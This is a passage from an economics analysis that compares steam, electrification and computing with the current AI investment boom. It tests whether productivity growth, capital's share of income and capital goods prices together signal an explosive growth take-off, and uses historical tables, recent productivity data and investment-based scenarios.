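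There is good evidence for the basic pattern among firms. According to Agrawal and colleagues, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that measured productivity fell in the early years after firms invested in information technology and eventually rose, and attributed the dip to intangible investment. But a later improvement is not guaranteed. David Dranove and colleagues found that when American hospitals adopted electronic medical records, costs fell after a few years in areas with many health information technology workers. Elsewhere, costs were still substantially higher six years after adoption, with little benefit. A dip alone therefore doesn't show whether the investment will eventually succeed or has failed.

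The J-curve fits electrification fairly well, since productivity grew little for decades while mills added motors to their old layouts, and then it surged. It fits computing less well, because the productivity slowdown started too early for computers to have caused it. And if the heavy spending of the late 1990s had created large gains that were not yet measured, they should have kept measured growth high well after 2004.

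### Whether any surge lasted

Over a century or more, the question is whether growth settled at a higher rate after a technology spread, or went back to where it had been. Gordon's 2016 estimates for the United States, which Bakker and colleagues report, suggest one long wave. The other estimates cover different years and parts of the economy but have a similar shape:

| American TFP growth, per year | Around 1900 | Early to mid-century | Post-war decades | After about 1970 |
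|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gordon | 0.46% (1890–1920) | 1.89% (1920–70) | Same period | 0.64% (1970–2014) |
| Crafts and Woltjer | 0.91% (1890–1913) | 2.27% (1913–50) | 1.67% (1950–74) | 0.56% (1974–90) |
| Bakker and colleagues | Not given | 1.86% (1929–41) | 1.98% (1948–60), 2.21% (1960–73) | Not given |

By Gordon's figures, growth was about 1.4 points faster for fifty years and then fell back almost to its old rate. The extra growth was enough to double the output that Americans got from given amounts of labour and capital. An economist in 1970 would have had good reason to mistake this for a lasting acceleration. The acceleration was also modest by the standards of the AI growth models. Even in 1913–50, the fastest of these periods, output per hour grew by 3.3% a year.

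Electricity cannot have produced the whole wave. Even Crafts's older, higher estimate of its contribution, 0.98 points a year, is less than the 1.4-point rise, and it covers only the 1920s. The wave is better described as many overlapping one-time gains from motors, cars, chemicals, schooling and much else. Growth stayed high while new gains kept arriving. A higher level of productivity and a faster growth rate are therefore less distinct in practice than in theory, because a steady supply of one-time gains looks exactly like a faster rate while it lasts.

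Computing did less. Its best years fall inside Gordon's final period, in which TFP growth averaged only 0.64% a year.

Britain is the best example of a permanent increase in productivity growth. TFP growth there was about zero in 1760–80, 0.3% a year in 1780–1831 and 0.75% in 1831–73. It was very low again in 1899–1913, though Crafts thinks the choice of end years exaggerates the drop. It then recovered to 0.9% in 1913–50 and 1.2% in 1950–74, and Britain never went back to the near-stagnation of the 1760s.

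Steam does not explain much of this either. Crafts (2021) argues in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology* that the essence of the industrial revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the pace of technical progress in the long run. Growth accounts cannot confirm this, because they record the inventions that people used, not what made inventing easier. But it would explain why growth stayed higher after the gains from each invention had ended. Crafts suggests that AI could have a similar effect if it makes research more productive. In that case, it would be a mistake to judge AI's effect early, since British TFP grew by only 0.3% a year for half a century after 1780, while the new way of inventing was becoming established.

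## The three series side by side in each episode

No episode has reliable data showing that productivity growth rose, capital's share grew and capital goods prices fell faster at the same time. The table compares each period with the one before it. Prices are relative to consumer goods or output unless the entry mentions wages.

| Episode | Productivity growth | Capital's share of income | Price of capital goods |
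|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain, 1780–1830 | Rose a little | Rose, mostly before 1800 | No reliable series |
| Steam, Britain, 1830–1870 | Accelerated | Rose until 1850–60, then held steady | No reliable series |
| Steam, United States, 1850–1880 | Fast around 1870, earlier pace uncertain | Rose until about 1871 (David) or held steady (Budd) | Fell between 1859 and the 1870s |
| Electrification, United States, 1894–1919 | Slowed | Held steady or fell | Rose slightly, or fell fast in 1905–20 if electricity stands in for equipment |
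| Electrification, United States, 1919–1929 | Accelerated sharply in factories | Held steady or fell | Roughly steady, but fell relative to wages |
| Computing, United States, 1973–1995 | Slowed | Held roughly steady | Equipment kept falling by about 3% a year |
| Computing, United States, 1995–2004 | Accelerated | Held steady until about 2000, then rose | Computers fell faster in 1994–99, but capital as a whole did not get cheaper |
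| Computing, United States, 2004–2019 | Slowed | Rose until at least 2013 | Equipment fell more slowly |

### Near matches before computing

American steam appears to be the closest match, but the evidence for each of the three signs comes from a single disputed series. Capital goods got cheaper relative to output after 1859, though the Civil War tariffs may explain the fall. Capital's share of income rose in Paul David's series, but Budd's wage data show no increase over the same years. Productivity growth was apparently quite rapid around 1870, according to Jovanovic and Rousseau, but their figures begin in 1869, so they cannot show whether growth had sped up.

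In Britain, TFP growth and capital's share may have moved together. In Allen's growth accounts, TFP growth rose from 0.19% a year in 1760–1800 to 0.69% in 1800–30 and 0.94% in 1830–60, then stayed at about that rate until 1900. Capital's share in his data followed a similar pattern, doubling by the mid-nineteenth century and then levelling off. In Crafts's figures, the two rose at different times, with most of the rise in capital's share before 1800 and most of the rise in TFP growth after 1830.

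Even on Allen's figures, the yearly cost of using capital rose, whereas an AI growth acceleration would lower it. The return on capital doubled, so the price of machines and buildings would have had to halve relative to other goods just to keep that cost steady, and there is no good evidence that it did.

Productivity clearly accelerated in the United States in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999) estimate in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that trend growth in manufacturing output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29. But equipment was slightly more expensive relative to consumer goods in the late 1920s than before the First World War, and capital's share was level or falling.

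If σ is below one, this is roughly what we should expect. Capital goods got 28% cheaper relative to unskilled wages between 1910–14 and 1925–29. With σ at 0.6, the income-share formula gives a fall in capital's share from 44% to about 41%. In Kendrick's series, the share fell from 44% to 40%. The close agreement is partly luck, since Kendrick's 40% is an average for 1905–27 and the formula needs the cost of using capital rather than the cost of buying it. But when σ is below one, cheaper capital lowers capital's share unless automation pushes the other way, which is a problem for a test that looks for all three signs together.

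Kendrick's long averages could also hide a rise in capital's share within the 1920s. Bengtsson and Waldenström find in *Capital Shares and Income Inequality* that capital's share and the income share of the rich have tended to move together over the past century, most strongly in Anglo-Saxon countries. Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez's estimates from tax records show that the top tenth of Americans received a growing share of income during the 1920s, so capital's share may have risen for a few years too. If it did, the 1920s would be a closer match than the table suggests.

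### The order of the signs after 1995

In the computer era, the three signs came mostly one after another. Computer prices fell fastest in 1994–99, and productivity growth picked up in about 1995. Capital's share started its main rise only around 2000. By then capital goods prices were falling more slowly relative to wages, but productivity growth stayed high until about 2004, so fast productivity growth and a rising capital share coincided for about four years. Statistical tests for changes in trend give similar dates for productivity. Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat (2014), in *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries*, find an upward break in the United States in the mid-1990s and a downward one in the mid-2000s.

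A defender of Nordhaus's model could reply that capital's share responds late, because firms need years to reorganise around cheaper machines. The larger share should then have made growth faster, and growth slowed instead. But the expected gain was tiny. In the growth equation, a change in capital's share of $\Delta\alpha$ changes output growth by

$$\Delta g_Y = \Delta\alpha\,(h + g_K - n)$$

The term in brackets is how much faster effective capital grows than labour. If that is 2 percentage points a year, a six-point rise in capital's share, about what the United States had between 1967 and 2013, adds only 0.12 points to annual growth. Other influences on growth could easily have hidden an effect that small. The slowdown after 2004 therefore does not refute the mechanism, but it suggests the mechanism was too weak to matter much. The order of events also fits Grossman and colleagues' explanation,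 in which slower growth raises capital's share.

The series moved in a different order in earlier episodes, and the order in one episode did not predict the order in the next. In Crafts's figures for industrial Britain, capital's share rose first and productivity growth followed decades later. During electrification, productivity surged but capital's share had no lasting rise.

### False alarms in 1929 and 2000

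Suppose an economist had run Nordhaus's tests in 1929 and in 2000, using the figures that historians and statisticians have compiled since. For 1929, electricity's share of factory power has to stand in for information capital.

| Test | In 1929 | In 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | Positive: factory TFP growth up from 0.2% to 5.3% a year | Positive: growth in output per hour up from 1.5% to 2.4% a year |
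| Wage growth rises | Positive: real industrial wages up 50–70% in about a decade | Barely positive: up from 1.8% to 2.0% a year |
| Capital gets cheaper faster relative to wages | Positive: 2.2% a year, after no fall from the early 1890s to 1914 | Barely positive: 1.5% a year, up from 1.4% |
| The new kind of capital gains ground | Positive: electricity's share of factory power up from just over 50% to nearly 80% | Positive: computing's share of business income up from 3.7% to 4.3% |
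| Capital's share of income rises | Negative | Negative |

Four of these five tests are positive in 1929, a stronger signal than Nordhaus found in his own data in 2015. The tests on wages and prices largely measure the same change in wages, as they do in his draft.

Factory TFP growth fell to about 2% a year in 1929–37, according to David and Wright. Extending the trend from the 1910s and 1920s in a straight line would have predicted growth of 20% a year in about 1953. Even assuming that growth would continue at 5.3% a year would have predicted a 51% gain from 1929 to 1937, compared with an actual gain of about 17%.

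Less dramatic forecasts would have done well. Capital goods kept getting cheaper relative to wages by about 2% a year until the late 1940s, and Gordon estimates that TFP in the whole economy grew by nearly 1.9% a year from 1920 to 1970. The economist of 1929 would have been right to think that something had changed for decades to come, but growth did not keep speeding up. Of the tests on the list, only the falling capital share pointed against a take-off.

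The signs were weaker in 2000. A straight line through the growth rates of output per hour in 1991–95 and 1996–2001 reaches 20% a year in the early 2100s, close to the date Nordhaus later got from capital's share. But growth then slowed. If computing's contribution to growth had stayed at its 1995–2004 level, output per hour would have been about 7% higher by 2012.

Jovanovic and Rousseau did extrapolate, expecting growth in the first half of this century to exceed that of the 1950s and 1960s. David and Wright had noticed that computers were spreading through American producers' equipment at almost exactly the rate at which electric motors had spread through factories in 1899–1914. They also saw signs of faster growth ahead, but warned that such a match is more likely to be a coincidence than evidence of a common cause.

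Requiring all the signs to appear at once would have avoided both false alarms. This is weaker support for the rule than it seems, because no date with good data meets it, and a rule that is never met can't produce false alarms.

### Other countries

The productivity surge of the 1920s was not largest where equipment prices fell most, as it should have been if cheaper equipment had driven it. In Collins and Williamson's data, equipment got 33% cheaper relative to consumer goods in Japan between 1910–14 and 1925–29, 27% cheaper in Britain and 23% cheaper in Sweden. It got about 4% more expensive in the United States, which had a far larger surge in manufacturing productivity than Britain. In figures that David and Wright report, TFP growth in the whole British economy rose only from 0.45% a year in 1873–1913 to 0.70% in 1924–37.

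The British price decline may be exaggerated, since most of it comes around 1920, where Collins and Williamson switch sources. Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, which would have held back productivity whatever machines cost.

The computer era offers a cleaner comparison, because firms in rich countries could buy much the same machines. The International Monetary Fund's *The Price of Capital Goods* documents that machinery got much cheaper in both advanced and developing economies, and labour's share of corporate income fell across much of the world. Yet Bergeaud and colleagues find that trend productivity growth slowed in the euro area in the mid-1990s, just as it rose in the United States. *The Past, Present and Future of European Productivity* (Bergeaud, 2024) finds that the gap between the two has widened since 1995. So in much of Europe machines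 got cheaper while productivity growth slowed, and in many countries there capital's share rose.

The mid-2000s slowdown was more widespread. Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic (2023), in *The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies*, find it in the large European countries as well as the United States, and attribute it mainly to slower TFP growth in both. This makes explanations specific to the United States less convincing.

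Over the longer run, productivity in other rich countries has had the same two waves as in the United States. *Productivity Trends in Advanced Countries between 1890 and 2012*, the published version of the trend-break study, covers 13 countries and finds a large wave after electricity and the other inventions of the late nineteenth century, and a smaller one after computing. Cette, Fernald and Mojon (2020), in *Long-run TFP Growth*, report the same two waves with data to 2015.

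It is less clear that the technologies account for the waves. In *Total Factor Productivity in Advanced Countries*, Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat adjust TFP for education and the age of equipment, and then for the spread of electricity and information technology. Both waves remain after these adjustments, which leave much of TFP growth unexplained.

Bergeaud and colleagues assume that capital earns 30% of income in every country and year, much as the British growth accounts use constant weights. Their data, which the Long Term Productivity project has since extended to 23 countries, can therefore show when productivity waves occurred but not whether capital's share rose with them.

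### How much three episodes can establish

If a general-purpose technology produced co-movement half the time, the chance of seeing none in three independent episodes would be $0.5^3$, or one in eight, so the record would not be very surprising. At the usual 5% significance level, three episodes without co-movement rule out only frequencies above about 63%. If we drop steam, for which the data on capital's share and prices are poor, the remaining two episodes rule out only frequencies above about 78%.

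Partial matches are also weak evidence. If each sign were a coin toss, at least two of the three would be positive in half of all episodes. Dividing an episode into shorter periods creates more chances to find a match. If the table split the computing era at 2000 instead of 2004, it would not show the brief overlap between fast productivity growth and a rising capital share.

The lags make this worse because they are long and variable: 80 years for steam and 40 for electricity. Almost any change in prices can be paired with some later change in productivity, which a different technology may have caused.

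The price series also leave out interest rates. Jovanovic and Rousseau find that real interest rates were about three percentage points higher during both electrification and the computer era than in 1930–70. For a machine that loses 15% of its value a year, a rise in the interest rate from 2% to 5% raises the yearly cost from 17% to 20% of the purchase price. That increase offsets more than five years of 3% annual price declines. Firms may therefore have had less reason to switch to machines in these eras than the purchase prices suggest.

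Other causes affected each series at about the same time as the technology did. The trend-break studies find that productivity trends often changed after wars, financial crises, supply shocks and major changes in policy. Immigration limits raised American wages just as factories were adopting unit drive. American unions grew quickly in the late 1930s and 1940s and shrank during the computer era, which could have lowered capital's share and then raised it even if technology had no effect. Trade made machinery cheaper after 2000. With three episodes and at least four rival causes, no statistical method can separate their effects.

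A larger sample of similar technologies would fill some of these gaps, but not the most basic one, which is that none of these episodes brought growth anywhere near 20% a year. History can therefore give a rough idea of how often the tests raise false alarms, but not of how often they would detect a real take-off.

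## What the three series show during the AI build-out

By late 2026, capital's share of American income was rising, possibly faster than before. Labour productivity was growing faster than in the 2010s, but the growth rate was no longer rising. AI services of a given ability were getting much cheaper, while some of the hardware used to provide them was getting more expensive. At most two of the three signs were therefore present, and it is doubtful that AI caused either of them.

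### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab keeps the kind of running scoreboard that Nordhaus had hoped for. Its Transformation Tracker follows 12 American series that should rise if AI is driving explosive growth. On July 1, 2026, it rated them as follows:

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business capital |
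| Mild | Real interest rates; information processing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, TFP, labour productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

None of the tracker's 12 indicators is the price of capital goods, so it covers only two of the three signs. In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab had rated real interest rates neutral too. That was the only indicator that had changed category by July.

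The supply-chain measures come closest to testing the feedback loop in Nordhaus's model, in which machines help to make more machines. They measure how much of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital across its whole supply chain. A share of 100% in electronics would mean that machines could build more machines without human labour, but the electronics share is flat or falling slightly.

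To rate a series, the lab estimates its trend up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and how far the series tends to stray from that trend. It then simulates many paths for the years after 2019, assuming the trend stopped in 2010. The lab calls the latest one-year average mild evidence of transformation if it is higher than 80% of the simulated values, and strong evidence if it is higher than 95%. It counts a value in the bottom fifth as evidence against transformation.

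The assumption about 2010 matters a great deal. Suppose a share rises by 0.12 percentage points a year and is typically about one point away from its trend. On a bell curve, the threshold for mild evidence (the 80th percentile) is then 0.84 points above the centre, and the threshold for strong evidence (the 95th) is 1.64 points above it. If the old trend simply continues, the share is 0.84 points above its 2010 level by 2017 and 1.68 points above it by 2024. It would reach the threshold for mild evidence five years before OpenAI released ChatGPT and the threshold for strong evidence two years after.

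The lab deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence, and it counts a series that had been falling only once the series recovers to its 2010 level. This method is reasonable for testing whether the economy is on the path in Nordhaus's model, where capital's share climbs for decades, but it cannot show that recent AI changed anything. The lab's own notes describe both strong indicators as continuing their historical upward trends.

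If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 series at mild or above. Six are at that level, more than chance would usually produce, but three of the six measure the weight of information capital in slightly different ways. One of those three, the share of information processing equipment, fell from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to its level of the early 2000s, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation, which seems right.

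### Faster productivity growth, but not accelerating

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, thinks the gains from AI have begun to arrive. In *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, Ma (2026) reports his estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the previous decade. The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace, which implied that output per worker was higher than previously thought.

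Brynjolfsson made this estimate in February 2026, before the government had published output for the last quarter of the year. The official figures are lower:

| Measure of American productivity | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, Brynjolfsson's estimate | 2025 | 2.7% |
| Labour productivity, official | 2025 | 2.2% |
| Labour productivity, official | Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |
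| TFP, official | 2025 | 0.8% |
| TFP adjusted for utilisation, San Francisco Fed | Year to the first quarter of 2026 | 0.07% |

The 2.1% figure, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026, is at the low end of the range for the past two years. Labour productivity is growing faster than it did before the pandemic (about 1.3% a year in 2013–19), but its growth is not speeding up.

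The last row of the table is the most discouraging for optimists. In a busy year, firms raise output partly by working their existing staff and machines harder, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tries to remove this effect. Its result implies that almost none of the year's roughly 2.5% growth in labour productivity came from better technology. One year of this series is weak evidence, because each figure is what remains after subtracting several uncertain estimates.

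The San Francisco figure appears in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, an essay by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. Luck attributes the faster growth to labour hoarding. Firms kept more workers in 2020 and 2021 than they needed because they expected demand to recover, then let the excess go. Output per hour rises as firms shed the surplus workers, but only until those workers are gone.

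Luck's main evidence is that output has grown at about its pre-pandemic pace while growth in labour input has slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year. In the technology boom of 1995–2000, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year from a norm of 3%. The industries that kept the most surplus workers through 2021 later had the largest slowdowns in hours growth. Luck also tried six measures of each industry's exposure to AI, one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. None predicted where hours growth slowed or where productivity accelerated.

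The comparison with the 1990s is less informative than the industry data, because a real improvement in technology could show up as steady output from fewer hours if immigration restrictions limit the supply of workers. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, before firms had access to today's much more capable AI systems.

Productivity grew about 1.1 percentage points a year faster than before the pandemic for roughly three years. For hoarding to explain this, firms would have had to start with about 3% more hours of labor than they needed, which is plausible. But each further year of above-normal growth would require a larger initial surplus, and growth was still above normal in the third quarter of 2026.

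In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board similarly find that AI's effect on aggregate productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than the spread of generative AI. They also find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This casts some doubt on Brynjolfsson's claim that the economy is moving into the "harvest phase" of the productivity J-curve, since few firms seem to have finished the reorganisation that is supposed to come first.

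The clearest gains are in the industries that make software and run data services. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) shows that since generative AI appeared, productivity there has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy. Bontadini and colleagues report that software-producing industries, about 6% of the American economy outside farming, contributed more than 40% of an acceleration in TFP growth, but they date that acceleration to 2017, well before generative AI.

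If annual productivity growth in an industry of that size rose by five percentage points, annual growth in the whole economy would rise by only about 0.3 points. Information technology's gains in the late 1990s were similarly concentrated in the industries that made it, and that surge ended within a decade.

### Pay falls below half of national income

In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total of all incomes earned in production. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 with a share below half.

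The remaining 50.4% includes capital's income, taxes on production such as sales taxes and tariffs, and what the self-employed earn from their own work. If, in round numbers, these taxes take 7% of income and the self-employed receive 7%, two-thirds of it for their work, then labour gets 54.3 of the 93 percentage points that go to either labour or capital. Labour's share would then be 58% and capital's 42%.

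The two measures can also move separately. If a new tariff brings in 1% of national income, employees' share of national income falls even if the division between workers and owners stays the same. If employees leave their jobs to work as contractors, their pay no longer counts toward employees' share, although they are still working.

The recent drop nevertheless looks fast. Employees' share fell by an average of 0.12 percentage points a year between 1970 and 2024, when it was 51.9%. It then fell another 2.3 points, to 49.6%, in about two years. That is roughly a point a year, twice the rate at which Nordhaus found capital's share rising after 2000.

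If the drop is real, it is the largest recent change in any of the three series, but two data points are weak evidence of a trend. Statisticians revise income data heavily, and the 2024 figure comes from an earlier set of accounts. Profits also vary widely from quarter to quarter. A fall of a point a year would mean that hourly pay was rising barely faster than the price of output while productivity grew by about 2%, which is possible but unusual.

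AI could raise capital's gross share simply because AI equipment wears out quickly. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year, since servers and chips last about four years. They estimate that large technology firms needed about $620 billion of this capital before the boom and about $1,670 billion after it. Replacing a quarter of the larger stock would cost $417 billion a year, or about 1.3% of American GDP in 2026. Replacing a quarter of the smaller stock would have cost 0.6% of GDP in 2022.

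If the firms earn enough to cover that cost, the gross capital share rises by about 0.7 points without making their owners richer. The true U.S. figure would be smaller because some of the equipment is abroad.

### Cheaper AI and more expensive chips

The research group Epoch AI (2026) estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold, or 92%, a year. Some costs have fallen faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent.

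Bontadini and colleagues built a price index that falls much more slowly. They collected the launch prices of 21 models released between March 2023 and March 2026. Providers charge by the token, a chunk of text of about three-quarters of a word, and each model's price in the index is the average of its prices for reading and writing a million tokens. They then divided the price by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number:

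$$\text{index} = 100 \times \frac{\text{price}/\text{score}}{\text{GPT-4's price}/\text{GPT-4's score}}$$

By this measure, AI became 38.5% cheaper each year. Without the adjustment for ability, token prices fell by 24.5% a year. Both estimates are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the adjusted index ranges from a 14% fall to a 56% fall, and the interval for unadjusted prices includes a small increase. The data also date at least one model too late, listing GPT-5 in January 2026 although OpenAI released it in August 2025.

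The two estimates differ so much because they follow different buyers. Epoch AI tracks a buyer who wants a fixed job done and switches to the cheapest model that can do it. Bontadini and colleagues mostly track a buyer who keeps buying the leading models. Providers have often charged about as much for a new leading model as for the last one, so this buyer mostly gets better answers rather than lower bills.

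Dividing by the score also assumes that a model scoring 150 does 20% more work per token than one scoring 125. The benchmark doesn't justify this assumption, because the zero point of its scale is arbitrary and a different zero would give a different rate of decline. A model that can finish a job where its predecessor failed may be worth far more than 20% extra. But newer models often use many more tokens to answer a question, so the price per token can fall faster than the price per answer. These problems make the index's rate of decline less reliable than its direction.

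Very little of this decline can show up in the official price of capital goods. Statisticians estimate American software prices from the cost of producing software and from comparisons of the same product over time. These methods cannot capture a sudden improvement in what a model can do. No official index tracks the price of AI services at constant quality. In the data that Bontadini and colleagues use for 12 countries, the cost of using information and communication technology fell by only 0.6% a year in 2011–19.

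Even a perfect price index for AI software would hardly change the measured average price of capital goods yet. Specialised AI software and services brought in about $72 billion worldwide in 2025, or 6% of software revenue. If their prices fell by 38.5% a year and statisticians recorded no change, they would understate the fall in software prices by about 2.3 percentage points a year. Software was 1.6% of American fixed assets in 2012, and with that weight the error in the price of all capital goods would be about 0.04 points a year. Bontadini and colleagues project that AI's share of the software market will reach 79% by 2035, which under the same assumptions would raise the error in software prices to about 30 points a year.

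The AI build-out has raised the prices of some physical capital goods. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen in the sectors that supply data centres directly, including memory chips.

AI can get cheaper even as chips get more expensive, because better software gets more work out of each chip. If a server costs 20% more but a new model needs only a tenth of the computing for the same answer, the hardware cost of that answer falls by 88%. In Nordhaus's terms, effective capital has become much cheaper, but a price index that compares one server with another would rise.

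The scarcity may be large enough to raise the average price of investment goods. Wachter and Wachter put the planned 2026 spending of five technology firms at 13.7% of American private investment, though part of that spending is abroad. At that share, a 10% rise in the prices these firms pay would raise the average by about 1.4%, whereas the growth models predict a fall. The scarcity need not last, since chipmakers can add capacity. But while it does, investment booms push capital goods prices up at the time when, under the test, they should fall.

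Scarce chips could also raise capital's share for a while, as scarce capital did in Allen's account of industrial Britain.

Cheap AI services, by contrast, might lower capital's share. Bontadini and colleagues used their estimates of how firms respond to prices to simulate a 10% yearly fall in the cost of information and communication technology. In the simulation, the technology's share of income fell to zero within 30 years, and labour's share rose. The estimates cover 1998–2019, so they cannot reflect any new ability of AI to do work that previously only people could do. Bontadini and colleagues acknowledge that such an ability could reverse the result.

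### What renting AI does to the statistics

Most firms rent AI through the cloud, and statisticians usually count the rent as a purchased service, not as capital income. They therefore record the same activity differently depending on who owns the computers.

Take a law firm that earns $100 in fees and buys $20 of supplies. It uses an AI system that is worth $4 a year. For simplicity, the cloud provider in this example has no employees and buys nothing from anyone else:

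| | Law firm, if it owns the system | Law firm, if it rents the system | Cloud provider, if the law firm rents | Law firm and provider together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added (sales minus purchases) | $80 | $76 | $4 | $80 |
| Wages | $52 | $52 | $0 | $52 |
| Capital income | $28 | $24 | $4 | $28 |
| Capital's share | 35% | 32% | 100% | 35% |

If the law firm switches from owning to renting, its lawyers work as before, but its capital share falls by about three points and its value added per hour falls by 5%, with the difference moving to the cloud provider.

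The totals for the whole economy do not change, but comparisons between industries become misleading because AI's users look less productive and its suppliers look more productive. Part of the information sector's strong performance may therefore be computing that was previously counted in other industries. The same problem could hide gains in the industry comparisons that Luck relies on, although it does not affect the finding about hours.

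Renting affects measured TFP less, because it lowers a firm's measured output but also leaves the rented system out of its measured capital. Bontadini and colleagues expect the loss of measured output to matter more while cloud spending is growing quickly, which would make TFP in AI-using industries look too low. But if firms pay about what the service is worth to them, the two errors should roughly cancel.

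Renting obscures more in the price of capital goods than in the other two series. The statistics don't count a subscription as a capital good, so the price index excludes falling subscription prices. It does include the servers that cloud providers buy, and scarcity has pushed up their prices.

Bontadini and colleagues counted cloud payments as capital income but could not separate payments for AI from those for ordinary storage and computing. Their result therefore shows that firms are using more rented technology, but not how much of it is AI. International accounting standards adopted in 2025 will treat some long-term contracts for dedicated cloud hardware as investment by the user, but they do not cover pay-as-you-go access, which is how most firms buy AI.

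Even the totals can mislead if cloud providers have market power. Bontadini and colleagues warn that the providers' extra profits could push up capital's measured share in the whole economy.

### A few very large buyers

A few companies account for most AI infrastructure spending. According to Wachter and Wachter, capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, with about $755 billion forecast for 2026. By October, the first four alone planned to spend as much as $740 billion, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

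Spending on this scale can move national statistics before AI makes anyone more productive. AI investment accounted for about a fifth of the 2.2% growth in American GDP over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025, or about 0.4 percentage points, which came from building data centres rather than using them. The few firms doing this spending also earn a growing share of all profits and bid against each other for chips. A change in any of the three series may therefore reflect what these firms are doing rather than a change in how the rest of the economy produces things.

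It also makes estimates of σ harder to interpret. If national data show firms replacing workers with AI capital, the pattern may come from a few AI developers using their own systems to write software. For this reason, Bontadini and colleagues call for firm-level data.

### What the spending implies

Wachter and Wachter start from the investment figures and ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the five firms' spending to break even.

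In their model, the amount of capital that firms want is proportional to productivity in the AI sector. If productivity rises $m$-fold, firms want $m$ times as much capital. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace a quarter of the existing stock, which gives the stock of $620 billion. Spending in 2024–27 comes to $2,452 billion, so

$$620 \times \big[0.25 + (m-1) + 0.75m\big] = 2{,}452 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m \approx 2.7$$

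The terms in brackets are a year's wear on the old stock, the extra capital firms want, and three years' wear on the larger stock. The AI sector produced about 3% of output before the boom, so GDP rises by about 5% when the sector's output grows 2.7-fold.

Almost half of the $2,452 billion is the authors' estimate for 2027, a year for which no firm had yet published a forecast. The result doesn't depend much on this estimate. If spending in 2027 only matched the 2026 forecast, $m$ would be about 2.4.

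The $155 billion for 2022 also includes spending on things like Amazon's warehouses, but this matters even less for growth. If half of the $155 billion was unrelated to AI and continued unchanged, $m$ would be about 4.4 instead of 2.7. This larger gain would apply to a sector half as large, so the effect on GDP would be the same.

Wachter and Wachter then suppose that AI productivity has a 50% chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029 and again in 2030:

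| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | AI sector's share of output | Addition to GDP | Addition to yearly growth, 2024–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% | 0.8 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 2.6 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% | 6.8 points |

Only the moderate scenario comes from the spending data. Wachter and Wachter had no evidence for the 50% probability of another jump, which they chose because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty. Even in the scenario they call a singularity, growth would average less than half the 20% a year that Nordhaus uses to define one.

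Spending also reflects only what managers expect. They may be wrong about AI, as telecommunications companies were about demand for fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s. Or each firm may be right about AI but wrong to expect to win most of the market, in which case the firms are collectively building too much. Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each firm as if it were the only survivor. The required rise in productivity still ranged from twofold for Amazon to sixfold for Oracle, so each firm's expectation of winning the market does not alone explain the spending.

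Current productivity data cannot show whether the managers are right. The moderate scenario adds 0.8 percentage points a year to growth, the same as the increase from 1.3% in 2013–19 to the latest 2.1%. That increase could reflect the boom starting when expected or the end of labour hoarding. Interest rates are not much more informative. If investors are moderately cautious, the three scenarios would raise the risk-free real interest rate by only 0.2 to 0.55 percentage points, which would be easy to miss among its ordinary movements.

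If this model is right, the other two series would not help either. Wachter and Wachter assume that capital always receives a third of income in both sectors and that a unit of capital always costs one unit of output. AI could therefore add 58% to GDP by 2030 without raising capital's share or lowering the price of capital goods.

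## Whether an AI acceleration would have to show these signs first

Nordhaus himself saw a reason why AI might not follow the pattern of earlier technologies. Steam and electricity let workers produce more, but mills and factories still needed people, so the supply of labour continued to limit output. A machine that could replace human intelligence might remove that limit. It might also speed up research years before it changed production in most of the economy, a sequence his tests would miss.

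### Research that speeds up research

In the acceleration that Nordhaus tested for, machines help to make more machines. AI could also help to make discoveries, some of which would make AI better at research. Economists study this possibility with an idea production function. Jones and Tonetti use the form

$$\dot Q = \bar q\,R^{\lambda}\,Q^{\phi}$$

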